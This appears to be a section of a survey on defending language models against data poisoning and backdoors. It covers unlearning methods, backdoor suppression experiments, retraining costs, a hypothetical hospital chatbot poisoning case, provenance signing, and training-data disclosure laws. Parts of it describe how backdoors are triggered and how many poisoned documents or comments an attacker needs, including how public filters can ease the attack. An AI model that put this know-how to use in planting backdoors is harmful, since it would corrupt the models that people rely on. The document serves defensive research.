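Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes exact unlearning, which gives the same distribution of models as retraining without the data, from approximate unlearning, which allows some difference. An exact method called SISA divides the training data into parts and saves checkpoints, so the developer has to repeat only part of the training. Like the partition defences in the previous section, it requires too much computation for large language models.

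Approximate methods take less compute but are unreliable against poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which is the best a provenance record could provide. None removed the effects of every type of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget. In one attack, the researchers added random noise to some training examples and later checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. This check can reveal traces of the data in a model that otherwise behaves normally.

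A common approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can leave a backdoor active but change its output. In a classifier, lowering the score of the attacker's chosen label raises the scores of all the others, including wrong ones. The trigger may then produce a different wrong label, and the model will pass a test that checks only for the attacker's label. Similarly, a chatbot trained to avoid "50 milligrams" might say 500 instead of the correct 5.

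Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. This reduced the effect of triggers in their tests on text classifiers, but the developer must know or reconstruct the trigger. They also say the method does not guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can sometimes suppress the backdoor with little training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals after three particular words. They trained the models on ordinary web text, with one trigger inserted into 1% of the samples but not followed by the planted behaviour. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress that backdoor, while the same amount of training without the trigger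 left the backdoors in place.

Suppressing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the model to German also removed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown ones too. These results suggest that this would remove some backdoors and miss others.

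The results by Bouger and colleagues are compatible with those by Pawelczyk and colleagues, because suppressing a known behaviour is easier than removing every effect of the data that caused it. Suppression may be enough for a developer who mainly wants the model to stop giving a dangerous answer. Provenance records can help by leading the developer to the poisoned documents, where they may recognise the trigger.

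### Retraining without the bad source

Retraining without the poisoned data removes its influence completely, but only if the developer has found all of it. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the developer had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise describe in *Potion* how the remaining poison brings the trigger back in the new model.

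If an attacker plants 1,500 documents in a pretraining corpus and the developer finds 80% of them, 300 remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A source record helps because it can list everything a supplier contributed, including documents that look harmless. It is less useful against an attacker who has spread the poison over many sources.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor even when they have identified only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that one unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a BadNets backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. In tests by Schoepf and Foster, the method reduced accuracy by an average of 5.68 percentage points, while their improved version reduced it by 1.41 points.

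A developer may also be able to restart from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the bad data. This works well when the data arrived in a separate stage, such as fine-tuning. It saves little in pretraining, where developers shuffle documents from all sources together. If *n* poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through training. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run.

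The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the developer could risk restarting from a later checkpoint. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few for their gibberish backdoor, a checkpoint 40% of the way through training, after about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, might be safe. Nobody seems to have tested this, and other backdoors may need fewer documents. The developer would also need a record of which documents the model trained on before each checkpoint.

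### One incident in three systems

Suppose an attacker takes over a medical publisher's website and changes a drug's starting dose to 50 milligrams. The publisher's texts supplied 2,000 passages in a hospital chatbot's retrieval index, 600 of the chatbot's 20,000 fine-tuning examples, and 5,000 documents in the underlying model's pretraining corpus. A pharmacist notices that the chatbot gives the wrong dose.

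The hospital can narrow down the cause in a few minutes. If the chatbot gives the right dose without the index, a retrieved passage is probably responsible. If the answer is still wrong, staff can ask the model from before fine-tuning. A right answer from that model points to the fine-tuning data, and a wrong one points to pretraining. All three could be poisoned, so the hospital should check each one.

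| System | What the records and tools can find | What someone can remove | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index | The responsible passage and the publisher's other passages | All 2,000 passages and any cached answers | Under a minute of computing, plus hours of reading |
| Fine-tuned model | All 600 examples, and their combined effect if the hospital retrains without them | Their whole effect on this model, by repeating the fine-tuning | About an hour on one GPU, plus testing |
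| Pretrained model | The 5,000 documents, if the corpus kept their addresses, but not proof that they caused the answer | Their whole effect by retraining, or perhaps just the wrong dose by further training | Almost a month on 1,000 GPUs to retrain, or about half a day on one GPU for further training |

The training time estimates assume six calculations per parameter for each training token, and GPUs that perform 400 trillion useful calculations per second. The fine-tuned model has 8 billion parameters and trains three times on examples of 500 tokens. The pretrained model has 32 billion parameters and trains once on OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens. The further training uses 84 million tokens, the amount in the 20 steps Bouger and colleagues used to suppress a backdoor. Correcting a false fact may take more or less.

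Repeating the fine-tuning would also remove a backdoor the hospital had never noticed, if the backdoor depended on the publisher's examples. The hospital would then need to replace every copy of the old model and check any models built from it, which its lineage records should list.

The hospital probably cannot retrain the underlying model, and the model's developer is unlikely to use a month of computing to correct one wrong dose. Until the next pretraining run, the hospital can add its own signed protocol to the index, so that the right dose is in the model's context when it answers, and the developer can fine-tune the current model to give that dose. The developer can then exclude the publisher's altered pages from the next run.

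## What provenance costs, and which data it would exclude

Tracking provenance requires computing time, storage, and labour to manage keys and review documents. The developer also has to exclude data that has no acceptable record, and rivals and attackers can learn from any records it publishes. For a web corpus, the lost data is by far the largest drawback.

### Computing and storage

At Patil's rate of 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, recording ten billion documents would require

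10¹⁰ × 0.006 seconds ≈ 16,700 processor-hours, and

10¹⁰ × 384 bytes ≈ 3.8 terabytes.

A thousand processor cores would finish in about 17 hours, and the records would fit on one hard drive. The pretraining run estimated in the previous section takes roughly 600,000 GPU-hours. Recording its 3.2 billion documents would take about 5,300 processor-hours, and an hour on a processor core is far cheaper than an hour on a GPU.

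Removing hidden text before hashing takes about 5 of the 6 milliseconds, and a pretraining pipeline may do this anyway. If a developer kept ten records per page, to separate an article from its comments, storage would rise to about 38 terabytes, which is still affordable.

These figures are extrapolated from Patil's small test on an ordinary Mac. They leave out checks for revoked certificates, copies of the original pages, records of later processing, and the work of getting publishers to sign anything. Spoczynski and colleagues measured less than 8% extra time for the processing records in small fine-tuning runs.

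### Labour and keys

Suppose the hospital has 3,000 old protocols and leaflets to add to its chatbot's index. At Patil's rate, the computer needs 18 seconds. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to read and sign each document, the review takes 500 hours. Someone also has to issue keys to authors, replace lost ones, cancel the keys of people who leave, and recheck everything signed with a stolen key. There seem to be no published measurements of how much work this is.

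The hospital could save the 500 hours by signing all the old documents without reading them, but any poison among them would then have a valid record. That poison could also weaken other defences. Patil's content checks compare new documents with the existing collection, so he tested what happens when that collection is already poisoned. No attack succeeded when up to 2% of the collection was poisoned. The success rate was 5.7% when 5% was poisoned, and about 13% when 20% was.

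On the open web, publishers would have to sign their own pages, and they gain little from doing so. Blogging software could sign pages automatically, which would quickly increase the number of signed pages because so many sites run on WordPress. But the software would also sign an attacker's blog, so a signature would prove little more than the page's address, which the crawler already records.

### What a signed-only corpus would leave out

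Hardly any web text has a credential, so a developer who admitted only signed text today would lose almost everything. Common Crawl supplies nearly all of Dolma 3, and Graf and colleagues note that it supplies all the documents in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. If every source except the websites in Common Crawl signed its documents, Dolma 3 would keep about 3% of its documents and the other two would keep none. A hash check excludes less, but it still rejected 62% of the surviving images in Conceptual Captions.

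Signing may become more common, but large organisations with technical staff would probably adopt it first. A village history society or a retired engineer might never sign anything. Often nobody is left to sign the material in older archives, because many of its authors are dead and many of the websites are gone. A library can sign its copy of a 2004 web page now, but that proves only what the library holds, not who wrote the page or whether someone altered it before the library saved it.

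Languages with little text online are in the worst position. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the web in such a language, so its speakers need protection more. But if only a few of its publishers sign their pages, a signed-only rule could remove most of the honest text along with the poison. A model might then answer questions about the hospital's drug well in English and badly in the other language, with no attacker involved.

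Nobody appears to have trained a large model only on signed text, and there is too little of it to try. Which data is lost may matter more than how much. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training an ordinary model on a third less text lowered its scores on standard tests by only about one point. But that comparison used the same mix of web pages throughout, whereas a signed-only rule would remove some subjects and languages almost entirely.

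Corpora limited to openly licensed text are the closest real example of restricting training data by source. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing budgets. This is encouraging for small models, but eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens at four bytes per token, while OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text. Also, the sources that license text openly are not necessarily the ones that would sign it.

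Developers already discard most web pages for poor quality, so discarding data is not a problem in itself. The trouble is that a missing signature is weak evidence of poor quality. A developer could lose less by accepting weaker records and trusting them less. Patil proposes four levels, though the test covered only full signatures:

| Record | Highest trust value |
|---|---|
| Web address confirmed by an encrypted connection | 0.5 |
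| Hash recorded when the document arrives | 0.6 |
| Agreement with several official sources | 0.8 |
| Full signed record | 1.0 |

A crawler can create the first two records for nearly every page without the publisher's help, so requiring them would exclude hardly any data. It can also create them for an attacker's own website, so they cannot keep poison out. They do let a developer find and remove everything from that website later.

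### Authors who cannot safely sign

Some people have good reasons not to sign what they write. A nurse who warns on a forum that a hospital is giving the wrong dose may lose their job if a signature identifies them. A false name on the certificate gives only partial protection, because anyone can link the posts signed with the same key, and one careless post can reveal who wrote them all. If the signatures are in an append-only log, the nurse can't withdraw them. And if developers exclude unsigned text, models won't learn from people who stay anonymous for safety.

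Defenders of signing can reply that the author need not be the signer. A newspaper can check a confidential source's identity in private and sign the article itself. Newspapers already handle confidential sources this way, but it helps only people who find a willing publisher.

Contributors could also use anonymous cryptographic credentials, which can prove that a text comes from, say, one of 4,000 licensed nurses without revealing which one. Some designs reveal when the same member signs twice on the same topic, so one nurse cannot pose as several. However, if one of the nurses attacks the dataset by submitting a false drug dose, the developer cannot look up that nurse's other texts. A group manager who could reveal names would solve this, but a court or government could then force the manager to do so.

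To defend against poisoning, a developer needs to know which texts share a source, so that it can limit that source's influence or remove its contributions. It doesn't need anyone's legal name. But the link between texts also puts the nurse at risk. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to keep the link private. For example, it could record the source of each comment as a code computed from the account name using a secret key. Staff could still find all the comments from one account, but outsiders who obtained the records without the key could not easily work out the names. The nurse would have to trust the developer with the key.

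### What the disclosure laws require

A developer can keep detailed provenance records without publishing any of them. Two recent laws require developers to publish some information about their training data, mainly for the benefit of copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal data may be in the training set. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train any general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers have to cover under California's AB 2013.

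| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | The number of data points, with ranges and estimates allowed for changing datasets |
| Datasets | Names of public datasets that exceed 3% of the public data of their type | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Crawled websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, or fewer for small firms | No separate list |
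| AI-generated data | The models that produced it, by name if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Individual documents | Not required | Not expressly required |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; the state would probably use its unfair competition law |
| Timing | New models from August 2025, enforced from August 2026; older models by August 2027 | From January 2026, for systems released since 2022 |

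Compliance with the EU rule began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 summaries by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave them an average grade of C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

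OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra has the same gap. OpenAI describes types of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", where the template calls for a list of domains. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not say which of the many versions it used. It is more specific about AI-generated data, which it says came from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models. That could help someone studying subliminal learning, but the summary does not include the instructions those models received.

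The rule itself may cause some of the vagueness. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it was unclear whether to count the top 10% of domains separately for each type of content or all together (*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*). Enforcement has only just started. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq (2026) reports that requests sent that month to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerned their security practices.

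The Californian disclosures can be even shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the disclosure's style that Claude wrote it and that developers are not taking the law seriously. An AI-written disclosure could still be accurate, so its style is weak evidence about its content. The law may also apply to much smaller organisations, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot for the public. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law applies to them.

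Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 in December 2025. It said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. A district judge refused to block the law in March 2026. Popular AI reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

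### Why the summaries cannot reveal poisoning

Even a complete EU summary would be far too coarse to reveal a poisoning attack. If a developer used ten trillion tokens of public text, a public dataset of almost 300 billion tokens would fall below the 3% threshold for naming it. That is about 700,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used. An attacker's own website would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains. If the attacker used comments instead, the summary might list the hospital's domain, but it would not show what strangers had written there.

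The summaries also contain no hashes, so nobody can use them to check whether a file has changed. The EU template requires information about retrieval indexes only if the model learns from them, because the law covers training data. Neither law requires a detailed account of how a developer selected examples from a dataset, although Hu, Koyejo and Potts showed that selection alone can plant a trait. Orr (2026) argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws leave the practices and reasons behind AI systems hidden.

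AB 412, a bill that California's legislature was considering in June 2026, would go further and require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it. This is a good objection to requiring a list of copyright owners, since a web page may not identify its owner, but it is much weaker against requiring a list of addresses and hashes, which a crawler can record in a few terabytes of storage. Addresses and hashes are also more useful for tracing poison.

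### Does publishing the records help attackers?

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders find problems that developers miss or hide. In a brief defending AB 2013, AI researchers and organisations argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and contaminated benchmarks, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Poisoning research partly supports this. Carlini and colleagues could check LAION-400M for signs of an attack because its list of addresses was public, and Zhang and colleagues found a page from a crawler trap in FineWeb because anyone can search that corpus. Neither group could have done this with only a summary of the data. However, neither found a successful malicious attack, so the benefit of scrutiny is still partly hypothetical.

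Graf and colleagues raise the opposite concern. Developers of open corpora publish their exact sources and filtering programs, so an attacker can choose targets and test drafts against the real filters. The researchers say that the size of this advantage remains to be analysed, but their own figures allow a rough upper limit for attacks through comments. An attacker who skips pages without comments needs about

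250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

attempts to place 250 documents. An attacker who also knew exactly which pages would pass the filters would need only 250 / 0.719, or about 350. Knowing the filters could therefore make the attack up to 18 times easier. This assumes that the crawler returns to the same pages and that moderators leave the comments alone.

That is a substantial advantage, since one person could post 350 comments by hand. But an attacker with automated tools can post 6,300, so keeping the filters secret makes the attack harder without preventing it. An attacker can also practise on public filters and hope that a closed developer's are similar. Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to justify giving up outside scrutiny altogether, though it does justify being careful about when to disclose the filters.

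A developer could publish the addresses and hashes of a corpus after freezing it, when an attacker can no longer add anything to it. The next corpus will probably use many of the same sources, so the developer should keep the schedule of future crawls and the exact filter settings private. Independent auditors could examine those under a confidentiality agreement. If the hospital later discovered the stranger's comment, it could look up its page in the published list and warn the developer. It would also need to know whether the crawler had visited after the comment appeared. If the corpus was built from Common Crawl and the developer had named the version, the hospital could check this in the public archive.
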